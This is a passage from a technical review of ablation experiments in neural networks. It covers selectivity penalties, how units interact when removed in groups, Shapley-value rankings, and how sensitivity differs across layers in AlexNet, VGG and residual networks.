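The other check directly measured selectivity in linear combinations of units. For each layer, they searched for the rotation of the units' activity that made the resulting directions as selective as possible, then measured the selectivity of those directions on separate images. Their selectivity fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations as well as in single units. However, the rotated directions were always more selective than the units, and in the last two convolutional layers their selectivity was almost the same whatever the penalty. Much of the selectivity near the output therefore appears to have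 moved into combinations of units.

### Selectivity in the first epochs

If networks can manage with so little selectivity, it is unclear why ordinary training produces it. To investigate, Omkar Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs and measured selectivity after each epoch, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). ResNet-50 has four successive groups of layers, or modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high, at about 0.7, in the last.

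Ranadive and colleagues also ablated the networks at different epochs. They set increasing numbers of units in one module to zero, starting with the most selective or in random order, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell relative to the accuracy at that epoch. In the first and third modules, removing selective units did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, while the damage from random removal stayed about the same. The pattern was less clear in the second module.

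These ablations support a weaker claim than the paper's emphasis on early importance might suggest. In the first three modules, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch. Selective units mattered more early in training than later, but even then they mattered less than an average unit. In the last module, removing selective units did more damage throughout training.

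Suppressing selectivity at different times provides stronger evidence. Ranadive and colleagues trained five networks per condition, applying the same loss term to the first three modules with $\alpha = -20$. Networks with the penalty from the start performed much worse than ordinary ones, while those that received it only after one or more epochs did almost as well as ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that selectivity is essential during the first epoch. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the penalty applied from the start than when it began at epoch 5.

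This doesn't contradict the 2020 results, in which the penalty also applied from the start. With $\alpha = -1$, it made little difference to the ResNet-50 either. The harm appeared at −5 and became severe at −10 and −20, but penalties that large may do more than suppress selectivity. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about $\ln 1000 = 6.9$. With an average selectivity of 0.35, the penalty at $\alpha = -20$ adds 7, so at the start of training it is about as large as the classification loss.

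Batch size raises another doubt. Leavitt and Morcos calculated selectivity on each training batch, with an average of 20 or more images per class. The ResNet-50 training used batches of 256 images from 1,000 classes, so each batch covered only about 226 classes, most of them with a single image. If Ranadive and colleagues calculated the term the same way, it penalized units for responding differently to individual images, which is much more restrictive than penalizing class selectivity. An untrained network would have trouble learning anything useful under this penalty, while a network trained for an epoch would already have useful features.

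When Ranadive and colleagues switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network reached normal accuracy by about epoch 20, but when they left it on for 60 epochs, it never did. A network can therefore miss the early rise in selectivity and still recover, provided the penalty ends. Early sensitivity is also common in other kinds of training. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found that even very simple networks, which have no activation functions, are most sensitive early on to a deficit in one of their input pathways. To show that the first epoch is special for selectivity, an experimenter would need to compare the selectivity penalty with an equally strong but unrelated penalty applied at the same point in training.

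### Using a property and needing to learn it

Classifiers can do well with barely selective units, but a network that has learned selective units may still depend on them. For example, removing one unit from the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied could lower its accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

Facebook AI overlooks this difference when it argues in its summary that researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on "cat neurons" if networks without them recognize cats equally well. Someone who wants to know how a particular network recognizes cats has to examine the units it has, even if another network could do so differently. The training experiments do give a reason not to assume that a selective unit matters just because it is there.

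Changing selectivity during training also helps address redundancy. Morcos and colleagues found that removing selective units did little damage to overall performance, but this could have been because other selective units carried the same information. Lowering selectivity in all units at once leaves few such copies. Overall accuracy still held up, so these networks could evidently learn a substitute for selective units.

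The training experiments provide less evidence about whether particular selective units are harmful. The loss term affects all the weights it can reach, so the experiments can't show that the ResNet18 improved because certain units disappeared. Leavitt and Morcos also report accuracy over all classes together. A network whose units are less selective might do better on most classes but much worse on a few, a possibility over which Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues disagreed.

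Ablation at the end of training can fail to identify units that were useful only while the network was learning. The early-training experiments make it plausible that selective units are of this kind, but don't prove it.

Whether a network can do without selectivity also depends on the test. According to Facebook AI, less selective networks coped better with blur and noise but were more vulnerable to images altered to fool them. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) found that when 90% of the training labels were wrong, the classifiers that performed better tended to rely on features that responded to a single concept. This is a correlation, so the features may not have caused the better performance.

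### Newer experiments

Neither study seems to have a direct replication from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer experiment penalizes class structure across a whole network instead of in single units. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, recorded whether each neuron's output was positive, and added a penalty when two images of the same class produced similar patterns. With the penalty, one network still classified 97% of its training images correctly, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with six-layer networks, in which training accuracy was near-perfect while test accuracy fell toward chance.

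Together with the 2020 results, this suggests that networks need images of the same class to produce similar activity across many units, but do not need single units to represent a class. The penalty itself may explain part of this contrast, because if training pushes images of the same class apart in every hidden layer, the output layer can use little except memorized examples to classify them. The networks also differ from those of Leavitt and Morcos in architecture and data, so testing both penalties in the same convolutional network would give more convincing evidence.

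Researchers can combine the two approaches by changing how a network is trained and then ablating its units. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) did this for fully connected digit classifiers, using two standard penalties on the size of the weights. Without a penalty, the neurons contributed fairly evenly. With either penalty, accuracy depended on fewer neurons, and removing the 40 most important ones reduced it to chance. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) found that a different change to training, in vision transformers, made a network's behavior depend on fewer units without making those units more specific to a class. Its measure of specificity used only the dataset's 100 classes, so it could have missed units that became more specific to a texture or a part of an object.

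## Removing units in groups: redundancy and interaction

A small drop in accuracy after removing one unit may mean that the network doesn't use that unit or that another unit compensates for its loss. Removing units together can distinguish these cases, but the results are easy to misread even with only two units.

### Toy networks with two units

Suppose units $u$ and $v$ both output 1 for images that contain a loop and 0 for all others. A neuron in the next layer adds their outputs and switches on if the sum is above 0.5. The network's accuracy is 0.9 when this neuron works and 0.1, which is chance, when it never switches on. With only one of the units left, a loop still gives a sum of 1, so removing either unit alone doesn't change accuracy. Removing both keeps the neuron off for every image, and accuracy falls by 80 percentage points.

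If the neuron's threshold is raised to 1.5, the neuron needs both units to reach it, even though they are still exact copies of each other. Removing either unit causes an 80-point drop, and removing the other as well causes no further drop.

Units can also depend on each other without being copies. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, describe two units that are each on for half of the images in each of two classes. An image belongs to the first class if exactly one of the units is on, and to the second class otherwise. Neither unit carries any information about the class by itself, but together they determine it. If the next layer combines them correctly, accuracy is 100%, and removing one or both reduces it to 50%, which is chance.

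Ghorbani and Zou also describe a pair that helps the network when both units are present or both are absent, but harms it when only one is present. One unit might correct an error that the other introduces. The table gives the drops in accuracy for all four pairs and the interaction $I(u,v)$, which is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops. The numbers for the last pair are made up.

| Pair | Drop without $u$ | Drop without $v$ | Drop without both | Interaction |
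|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, either is enough | 0 | 0 | 80 | +80 |
| Copies, both needed | 80 | 80 | 80 | −80 |
| Informative only together | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| One corrects the other | 30 | 30 | 0 | −60 |

When removing two units together lowers accuracy by more than the sum of their separate drops, as Meyes and colleagues often found for pairs in their digit classifier, each unit can compensate for the loss of the other. When the joint drop is smaller than the sum, the two units may be useful only together, or one may be useful only because of the other. Chance level can also make the joint drop smaller than the sum. If a network has 90% accuracy, chance level is 10%, and removing either of two unrelated units lowers accuracy by 50 points, removing both can't lower it by 100 points.

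The two pairs of copies carry identical information but have opposite interactions, because the next layer combines them differently. Amjad and colleagues call identical units redundant because either can replace the other once the outgoing weights are adjusted. In the network with the threshold of 1.5, doubling the weight of $v$ would make up for the loss of $u$. Ablation doesn't adjust the weights, so removing one unit causes a drop of 80 points even though its information is still fully available.

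### Testing every combination

A group of $n$ units has $2^n$ subsets, so experimenters can test all of them only if the group is small. Two recent experiments did this in language models. In one of them, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then tested all 64 subsets of the group. They measured damage by the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, which is zero if the predictions are unchanged.

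| Neurons removed from the group of six | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| These two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |
| All except the strongest | 0.68 |

The strongest of the six neurons can produce most of the group's effect by itself, but removing it alone does almost no damage, so a single removal would miss it. The damage from removing the whole group is less surprising, because Shilov and colleagues had selected groups and prompts for which joint removal changes the prediction. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

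Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in three small language models. He replaced the neurons' outputs with their outputs on a simpler question, rather than removing the neurons. For example, this could change a model's answer about the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country from "Paris" to "France". He measured the effect on the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the alternative.

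The effects on the margin were nearly additive. A subset's effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the threshold Yavuz had set. But when the full group could change the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could often each change it too, as happened for 17 of 28 questions.

Neurons can have nearly additive effects even when different subsets are interchangeable, because the answer changes only when the margin crosses zero. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3.5 and each of eight neurons contributes 1 to that lead. Removing any four of them changes the answer, so removing either of two separate groups of four is enough to change it, even though no neurons interact.

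### Cumulative ablation

A layer has too many subsets of units to test them all, so experimenters usually use cumulative ablation. They put the units in some order, remove them one after another without restoring any, and plot accuracy against the number removed. The area under the curve summarizes robustness in one number.

When units are removed in random order, redundancy keeps the early part of the curve high. Suppose a layer represents ten features, each in two copies, and loses a feature only when both copies are gone. After $m$ of its 20 units are removed, the expected share of lost features is $m(m-1)/380$.

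| Share of units removed | Features lost, one copy each | Features lost, two copies each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 24% |
| 75% | 75% | 55% |

A flat start isn't proof of redundancy, however, because a network with wide margins can also lose several features before its answers change.

Removing neurons in ranked order gives more information, especially if the experimenter does it both from the most important down and from the least important up. In a network that Amjad and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, about 70 neurons in the third hidden layer were enough to preserve accuracy, and removing those 70 destroyed it, so the rest of the layer was idle. In the fourth hidden layer, the top 100 neurons were enough, but the network could still classify until about 250 were removed, so roughly 150 others could substitute for the top 100. A curve from only one direction would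 not have distinguished these redundant neurons from idle ones.

Accuracy can also rise as units are removed. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 by how consistently organized their feature maps were for images of the hognose snake. The intact network recognized 58% of these images. Removing the top 17 units reduced this to 9%, while removing the lowest-ranked 96% of units raised it to 92%. But they tested only snake images, so the rise shows only that the other units pull these images toward other classes, which is part of their function. The drop to 9% is better evidence that the snake class depends on a few units.

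### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues used random-order curves to compare networks that learn a pattern with networks that memorize. They shuffled some or all of the training labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A shuffled label has no relation to its image, so a network can reproduce it only by memorizing that image. All the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on their training images, so the curves started at almost the same point. They averaged the curves over ten random orders.

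On all three datasets, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster loss. In the convolutional networks, the experiment covered only feature maps in the last three layers. Among 200 networks trained on unshuffled CIFAR-10, those that generalized worse also tended to lose accuracy faster.

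Morcos and colleagues explain that memorizing takes more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter in a network that memorizes. They found the same difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they added random noise to all units instead of removing some. Both results could also arise because networks classify memorized images by narrower margins, so a smaller disturbance changes the answer. Comparing the margins before ablation would help decide between the two explanations.

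Dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step, can be used to test redundancy because it encourages networks to store copies of the same information. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorizing network would make only enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used in training. They trained networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks trained on fully shuffled labels kept their accuracy until about the same share of units was removed, then lost it quickly. Networks trained on true labels were much more robust beyond that point. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) measured redundancy directly in networks trained on simple logic tasks and found that dropout increased it in the hidden layers.

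### Opposite answers within layers and across them

Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons by entropy, mutual information with the class and a version of class selectivity, all based on whether a neuron is on or off for each image. Entropy is highest when a neuron is on for half the images. Their version of selectivity measures how much a neuron's behavior on one class differs from its behavior overall.

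They first ranked all the hidden neurons of a network together by a quantity such as entropy, then removed neurons starting with the lowest-ranked. If the quantity indicates importance, this should do less damage than random removal, but it did about the same damage or more. In networks trained on MNIST with dropout, removing the 101 neurons with the lowest entropy left accuracy 51 points lower than removing 101 at random.

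Ranking neurons within each layer separately reversed the result. In the first hidden layer of the same kind of network, removing the 80 neurons with the lowest mutual information left accuracy 22 points higher than random removal did, while removing the 80 with the highest left it 47 points lower.

The relation within each layer reverses when the layers are combined, which is another instance of Simpson's paradox. The made-up example below has three units in each of two layers.

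| Layer | Mutual information (bits) | Drop when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing a more informative unit always causes a larger drop, so the rank correlation is 1. Over all six units it is −0.54, because the units in layer 2 are more informative but removing them causes smaller drops. Cumulative ablation makes the problem worse, because removing the three least informative units removes all of layer 1 and cuts the rest of the network off from the image. The networks in the dropout experiment had 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and most of the low-ranked ones were in the first layer, so removing 101 neurons removed nearly all of that layer.

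Amjad and colleagues argue that the paradox resolves their apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues, but it does so only partly, because Morcos and colleagues found negative or no correlations within layers, not positive ones. Differences between the networks may explain the rest. Amjad and colleagues used only fully connected networks, and when they trained these with batch normalization and dropout, ranked removal did about as much damage as random removal. Morcos and colleagues also used batch normalization in their convolutional networks.

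The relation had other exceptions. In small networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained with dropout on Fashion-MNIST, removing the least selective neurons from the first layer did more damage than random removal. Amjad and colleagues suggest that such a narrow layer has too few neurons for some to serve only one class. In a wider network trained on CIFAR-10, neurons with zero entropy mattered because they were always on. Their exact output may carry information that an on-off measure misses, but zero ablation could also have done the damage by removing a constant input to the next layer.

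Other researchers have measured redundancy from neurons' outputs without removing any neurons, and their results conflict. *Shannon observables* (2025) reports that redundancy about the correct label increases with depth in a deep classifier, which fits the view of Amjad and colleagues that deeper layers are more redundant. But Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, found that redundancy dominated the first layer, while synergy (information available only from several neurons together) dominated the last. Neither kind of measurement can replace ablation, because removing one of two neurons with identical outputs may or may not harm the network's performance.

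### The Shapley value

Ranking units by their single removals gives every copy of a feature a score of zero. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging a unit's contribution over many partly ablated networks. *Neuron ranking* (2019), which applies it to convolutional networks, explains the calculation through orderings. Start with no units and add them one at a time in some order. A unit's contribution is the change in performance when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. Equivalently, for a set $N$ of $n$ units,

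$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

where $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the units in $S$ work.

When $u$ and $v$ are copies and either is enough, accuracy is 0.1 with neither unit and 0.9 with one or both. Whichever unit joins first adds 0.8, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each unit a Shapley value of 0.4, while single removal gives each a score of 0. The Shapley values add up to 0.8, the full difference in accuracy between having both units and having neither.

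For the copies that the network needs together, whichever unit joins second adds 0.8, so the values are again 0.4 each. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly, but it is the same whether the units can replace each other or depend on each other. The single-removal score distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 when either unit is enough and 0.8 when the network needs both. Copies also split the credit, so if ten units all carry a vital feature and any one is enough, each gets only 0.08 and may rank below a less useful unit that has no copies.

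#### Estimating it in a large network

Inception-v3, the larger of the two networks that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its output layer, too many for any computer to try every order of removal. Their method, Neuron Shapley, combines three techniques to estimate the filters' Shapley values.

1. **Sampling.** It draws a random order, starts with the intact network and removes the filters one by one, fixing each at its mean output. The drop at each step is one sample of that filter's contribution. Averaging over many orders gives an estimate.
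2. **Truncation.** When accuracy falls below a set threshold, it stops and counts the remaining contributions in that order as zero. Inception-v3 collapses after losing about 10% of its filters at random, so this skips more than 90% of the steps.
3. **Bandit sampling.** The name comes from the problem of a gambler who must decide which slot machines are worth more tries. The method keeps a confidence interval for every filter and draws new samples only for those that might or might not belong to the top 100. It stops when it has separated the top 100 from the rest.

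In SqueezeNet, the bandit step reduced the number of samples to about 9% of what plain sampling needed. The calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Because of truncation, nearly all the contributions that count come from versions of Inception-v3 that have lost up to a tenth of their filters. A high value therefore shows that a filter matters in an already damaged network, but the filter may matter less in the intact one.

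#### Ten filters in Inception-v3

Ghorbani and Zou ranked the filters on one half of the ImageNet validation images and tested the removals on the other half.

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 with the highest Shapley values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest Shapley values | 8% |
| 20 at random | No change |

The large effect of removing ten filters, less than 0.1% of the total, is consistent with the small effects of single removals, such as the drops of less than 1 point that Zhou and colleagues saw in AlexNet. The average filter can be unimportant even if a few are critical. A random set of 20 has only about a 3% chance of including any of the top 30, so removing random sets rarely tests those filters. Many of the top filters were also in early layers, whose outputs all later layers depend on.

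Interaction probably also accounts for part of the damage. Removing the first ten filters together caused a 36-point drop, an average of 3.6 points per filter. If removing each one alone caused a 1-point drop, the other 26 points would come from removing them jointly. Removing each of the ten separately and comparing the sum of those drops with 36 points would show how much interaction contributes.

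Accumulated damage explains why Inception-v3 also fails when a random tenth of its filters is removed. On average, such a set of about 1,700 filters includes only three of the top 30, so most of the harm must come from many small disturbances across all the layers.

Ghorbani and Zou compared the Shapley ranking with a ranking by single removals for four classes, including zebras and dumbbells. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy on the class more effectively than removing those ranked highest by single removals. This supports the idea that single removals overlook important filters, though each class had only 25 test images. In a SqueezeNet that they trained with 50% filter dropout, removing the top filters did less damage than in an ordinary SqueezeNet. Removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance, so dropout had not made every important filter replaceable.

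*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applied Shapley values to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight blocks called experts in each layer. In one early layer, removing one expert lowered accuracy from 87.8% by 16%, while removing the other seven together caused no significant loss on the test tasks. Those seven therefore can't have been backups for one another on anything these tasks needed.

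### Groups picked by linear probes

Linear probes are another way to find units that seem important. Hayne and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, removing groups of units identified this way sometimes reduced performance and sometimes hardly changed it. They mention a neuron that was highly selective for the sentiment of a text but whose removal had a negligible effect.

The toy networks show why probes and ablation can disagree. A probe tests whether a group of units is enough to predict the class, while ablation tests whether the network can do without that group. If either of two copies is enough, a probe on one copy succeeds, but removing that copy doesn't reduce accuracy. For the pair that is informative only together, a linear probe on both outputs fails because no weighted sum of them can separate the classes, but removing either unit reduces accuracy to chance.

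Hayne and colleagues removed the 16 groups in each layer one at a time. The most selective and most active group mattered most in different layers for different classes. In AlexNet, it mattered most in the third convolutional layer for bookcases but in the second fully connected layer for juncos.

The experiment removed one group at a time, so the other 15 groups in the layer could still compensate. It would therefore miss redundancy between groups, just as removing single units misses redundancy between units. A layer with 16 groups has only 120 pairs, so an experimenter could test them all.

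## How results differ between layers, architectures and training methods

Repeating the same removal in every layer of a network gives a layer profile, which shows which layers are most sensitive. Published profiles differ. Morcos and colleagues found that early layers were more sensitive than later ones in all three of their networks, while Meyes and colleagues found that the 11th and 15th of the 16 convolutional layers in their VGG-19 were the most sensitive. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between networks, but some comes from how each group counted what it removed.

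### Three layer profiles

The most detailed profile comes from Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They damaged one layer at a time in a pretrained AlexNet with a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet. In one series of experiments, they set a random share of the layer's individual weights to zero. The table shows the results when that share was half.

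| Convolutional layer | Weights removed (about) | Top-5 accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,400 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 153,600 | 60.7% |
| 3 | 442,400 | At least 70.8% |
| 4 | 331,800 | At least 70.8% |
| 5 | 221,200 | At least 70.8% |

In another series of experiments, they removed whole filters at random by zeroing each filter's weights and bias. Removing 30% of the filters in the first layer reduced the network's performance by over 70% on average, and removing half reduced it by over 95%. In layers 2 to 5, performance fell roughly linearly as the share of removed filters grew. For nearly every layer and share, removing whole filters did more damage than removing the same share of scattered weights, possibly because a filter that loses only some of its weights can still roughly detect its pattern.

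Early errors pass through more layers than late ones, but Cheney and colleagues argue that this alone doesn't explain the profile, because the damage levels off from layer 3 to layer 5 instead of continuing to shrink. They suggest that the first layer's filters depend on one another and that the layer has no redundant features to draw on, since its only input is pixels.

The other two profiles come from quite different operations.

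| Study | Networks | What they removed | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Fully connected network (MNIST), 11-layer convolutional network (CIFAR-10), ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | One unit at a time, by zeroing its output | Early layers |
| Cheney and colleagues | AlexNet (ImageNet) | Random weights or filters, in increasing shares of one layer | The first layer |
| Meyes and colleagues | VGG-19 with batch normalization (ImageNet) | Groups of similar filters, 1% to 25% of one layer, by zeroing their weights | Two late layers |

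Morcos and colleagues report their finding in one sentence and give no figures for individual layers. In the VGG-19, the two late layers stood out more clearly when each group contained 10% of a layer than when it contained 25%.

### What a tenth of a layer means

VGG-19 has eight times as many filters in its last layers as in its first, so ablating the same percentage of each layer's filters removes many more from the last layers.

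| Convolutional layers | Filters per layer | 1% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 64 | 0.6 | 6 | 16 |
| 3–4 | 128 | 1 | 13 | 32 |
| 5–8 | 256 | 3 | 26 | 64 |
| 9–16 | 512 | 5 | 51 | 128 |

Removing 10% of each layer's filters means removing 6 from the first layer and 51 from the last. Removing 1% is impossible in the first two layers, because one filter is 1.6% of the layer.

Removing one unit at a time has the opposite problem, because it removes a larger share of an early layer than of a late one when layers widen with depth. This alone could make early layers look more sensitive. In the CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues, layers widen from 64 feature maps to 512, so one unit is 1.6% of the first layer and 0.2% of the last. Their fully connected network widens from 128 units to 2,048, and the blocks of their ResNet-50 widen from 256 output maps to 2,048.

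Removing the same percentage of filters from each layer favors finding damage in wide late layers, while removing the same number favors finding it in narrow early ones. Both results are in the direction their method favors. The percentage removed matters more if a layer holds many copies of each feature, and the number matters more if every filter detects something different. An experimenter could remove several different numbers of filters from each layer and plot the damage against both the number and the percentage removed.

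The AlexNet profile holds despite this objection. Removing half of the first layer, 48 filters, reduced performance by over 95%. Removing 48 of the third layer's 384 filters takes out an eighth of that layer, and would reduce performance by about an eighth if performance falls linearly. The first layer is thus more sensitive than the third whether one compares equal shares or equal numbers of filters.

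Width also can't explain why the 11th and 15th layers of VGG-19 stood out from their neighbors, since the last eight convolutional layers all have 512 filters. The result is more puzzling because Cheney and colleagues found no sign of a late peak in VGG-16, a closely related network, though they describe their results as preliminary. They added random noise to all the weights in one layer at a time, again using ImageNet. When the noise had the same spread as the layer's own weights, adding it to any layer after the fifth convolution reduced performance by less than 5.03%. The earlier layers were generally more sensitive, but noise in the second layer surprisingly reduced performance by only 3.56%.

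Noise and removal damage a network differently, so both profiles could be correct. But conv4_3 and conv5_3 might also have stood out because of the constants that batch normalization can leave behind in the VGG-19 when filters' weights are zeroed. Zeroing the filters' outputs instead would test this, and would be worth doing before treating the two layers as special.

### Removing a whole layer

Skip connections change what happens when a network loses an entire layer. A residual network consists of blocks, each with two or more convolutions, and adds each block's output to its input:

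$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}).$$

Here $y_{i-1}$ is the set of feature maps entering block $i$, and $f_i$ is what the block computes. Deleting the block sets $f_i$ to zero and leaves $y_i = y_{i-1}$, so the next block still receives everything the earlier blocks produced.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks. On CIFAR-10, most deletions made no noticeable difference. Deleting a block that shrinks the feature maps between stages of the network did more damage, but only a modest amount. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance.

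Veit and colleagues gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that they could remove a layer and connect its neighbors directly. The result is more informative than zeroing a whole layer would have been, because information about the image still reached the later layers, though in a form they had never received during training.

#### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. The signal can go through each block of a residual network or around it, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting one block leaves half of them, while a VGG network has only one path, and deleting a layer breaks it. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves one path in 1,024 (the paper mistakenly says about one in a million). The error rate after such a deletion was around 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network of this size.

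Long paths suffer most, because they go through more blocks and are more likely to include a deleted one. After $d$ deletions, the share of paths through exactly $x$ blocks that remains is

$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}.$$

For 54 blocks, this gives the following shares.

| Blocks deleted | Paths through 5 blocks | Through 10 | Through 17 | Through 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 81% | 69% | 50% |
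| 10 | 34% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.005% | Almost none |

Nearly all of the training signal came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, so Veit and colleagues regard these as the paths that matter. They argue that many of these paths survive 10 deletions, which fits the modest damage, and note that performance drops severely after 20. However, fewer than 2% of the longer paths survive 10 deletions, so "many" is an overstatement for those.

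The path count is useful, but the paths aren't separate networks whose outputs add up. Because $f_2$ is not linear, $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$ differs from $f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0))$, and deleting the first block changes what the second one computes. Most of the network's tolerance to losing a block may have a simpler explanation. If a block adds only a small correction to a large signal, the later blocks receive almost the same input without it. Shuffling the order of the blocks also raised the error only gradually, which fits this explanation well.

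#### Single filters in a residual network

Skip connections also matter when the experimenter removes only one feature map, because the result depends on whether they set it to zero before or after the block's output is added to its input. Suppose a channel enters a block with the value 10 and the block adds 1. Zeroing the block's output for that channel before the addition leaves 10, while zeroing the channel after the addition leaves 0 because it also removes what all the earlier blocks contributed. Both operations remove "one feature map", so a profile of a residual network is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which operation produced it.

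### Resetting a layer instead of removing it

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained a network, then reset one layer's weights to their initial random values and measured the error without retraining. In a second test, they gave the layer new random weights from the same distribution instead. They call a layer "critical" if resetting it clearly increases the error and "ambient" if it doesn't.

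In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to its own initial weights did serious damage only in the first layer. The other layers could evidently work with untrained weights, as long as the rest of the network had developed around them. Resets did less damage in wider networks and more in networks trained on the harder CIFAR-10 images.

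VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a similar profile, with sensitive early layers and robust late ones. This is compatible with the finding that removing any layer badly damages a VGG network, because a layer reset to its starting weights still passes on a randomly transformed version of its input, and the later layers are adapted to that particular transformation. An ambient layer is therefore one whose weights hardly needed to change during training, though the network may still need the layer itself.

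The robust late layers don't refute the late peak in Meyes and colleagues' VGG-19, because training might barely change a layer whose filters the network still uses. The datasets also differ, and ImageNet is far harder than CIFAR-10.

In residual networks, the sensitive parts were spread through the network instead of concentrated near the input. They tended to be the first block of each stage, where the skip connection has to resize the signal and can't just copy it. Resetting the other blocks to their starting weights, or giving them new random ones, mostly did little harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the copied signal outweighs what such a block adds, which supports the simpler explanation of the deletion results.

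The table gives the average rise in error, in percentage points, after resetting one block to its starting weights. It leaves out the first block of each stage.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| ResNet101 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| ResNet152 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

On average, a block matters less in a deeper network and more on a harder task. But blocks differ widely, especially in the ResNet50 on ImageNet, where the standard deviation was 5.4 points.

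Layers that tolerate being reset individually often don't tolerate being reset together. Resetting all the ambient blocks of a ResNet152 at once did serious damage, while resetting every second block did much less. Zhang and colleagues found that up to about half of a network's layers can be reset jointly if they are carefully chosen. Resetting layers one at a time therefore overstates how much of a network is dispensable, for the same reason that ablating single units does.

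They also trained networks without the blocks in question. The error was higher than for the full networks, by 0.7 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7 to 10 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks therefore benefited from having those blocks, even though resetting one of them in a trained ResNet152 raised the error by less than a point on average.

Meyes and colleagues found that units in their digit classifier were more important if their weights changed more during training. Across whole layers of the fully connected MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues saw no obvious relation between how far the weights had moved and how much resetting them hurt performance. In a VGG16, the weights of sensitive layers had moved further on average, but the largest single weight change in a layer did not indicate how sensitive the layer was. The amount of change seems more useful for comparing units within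 a layer than for comparing layers.

### Batch normalization and dropout

Two networks with the same architecture can respond differently to ablation because of how they were trained. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization, four of each, and removed feature maps cumulatively in ten random orders per network. The networks with batch normalization consistently kept their accuracy through more removals. Their feature maps were less selective for one class but had higher mutual information with the classes, so each map apparently held a little information about many classes.

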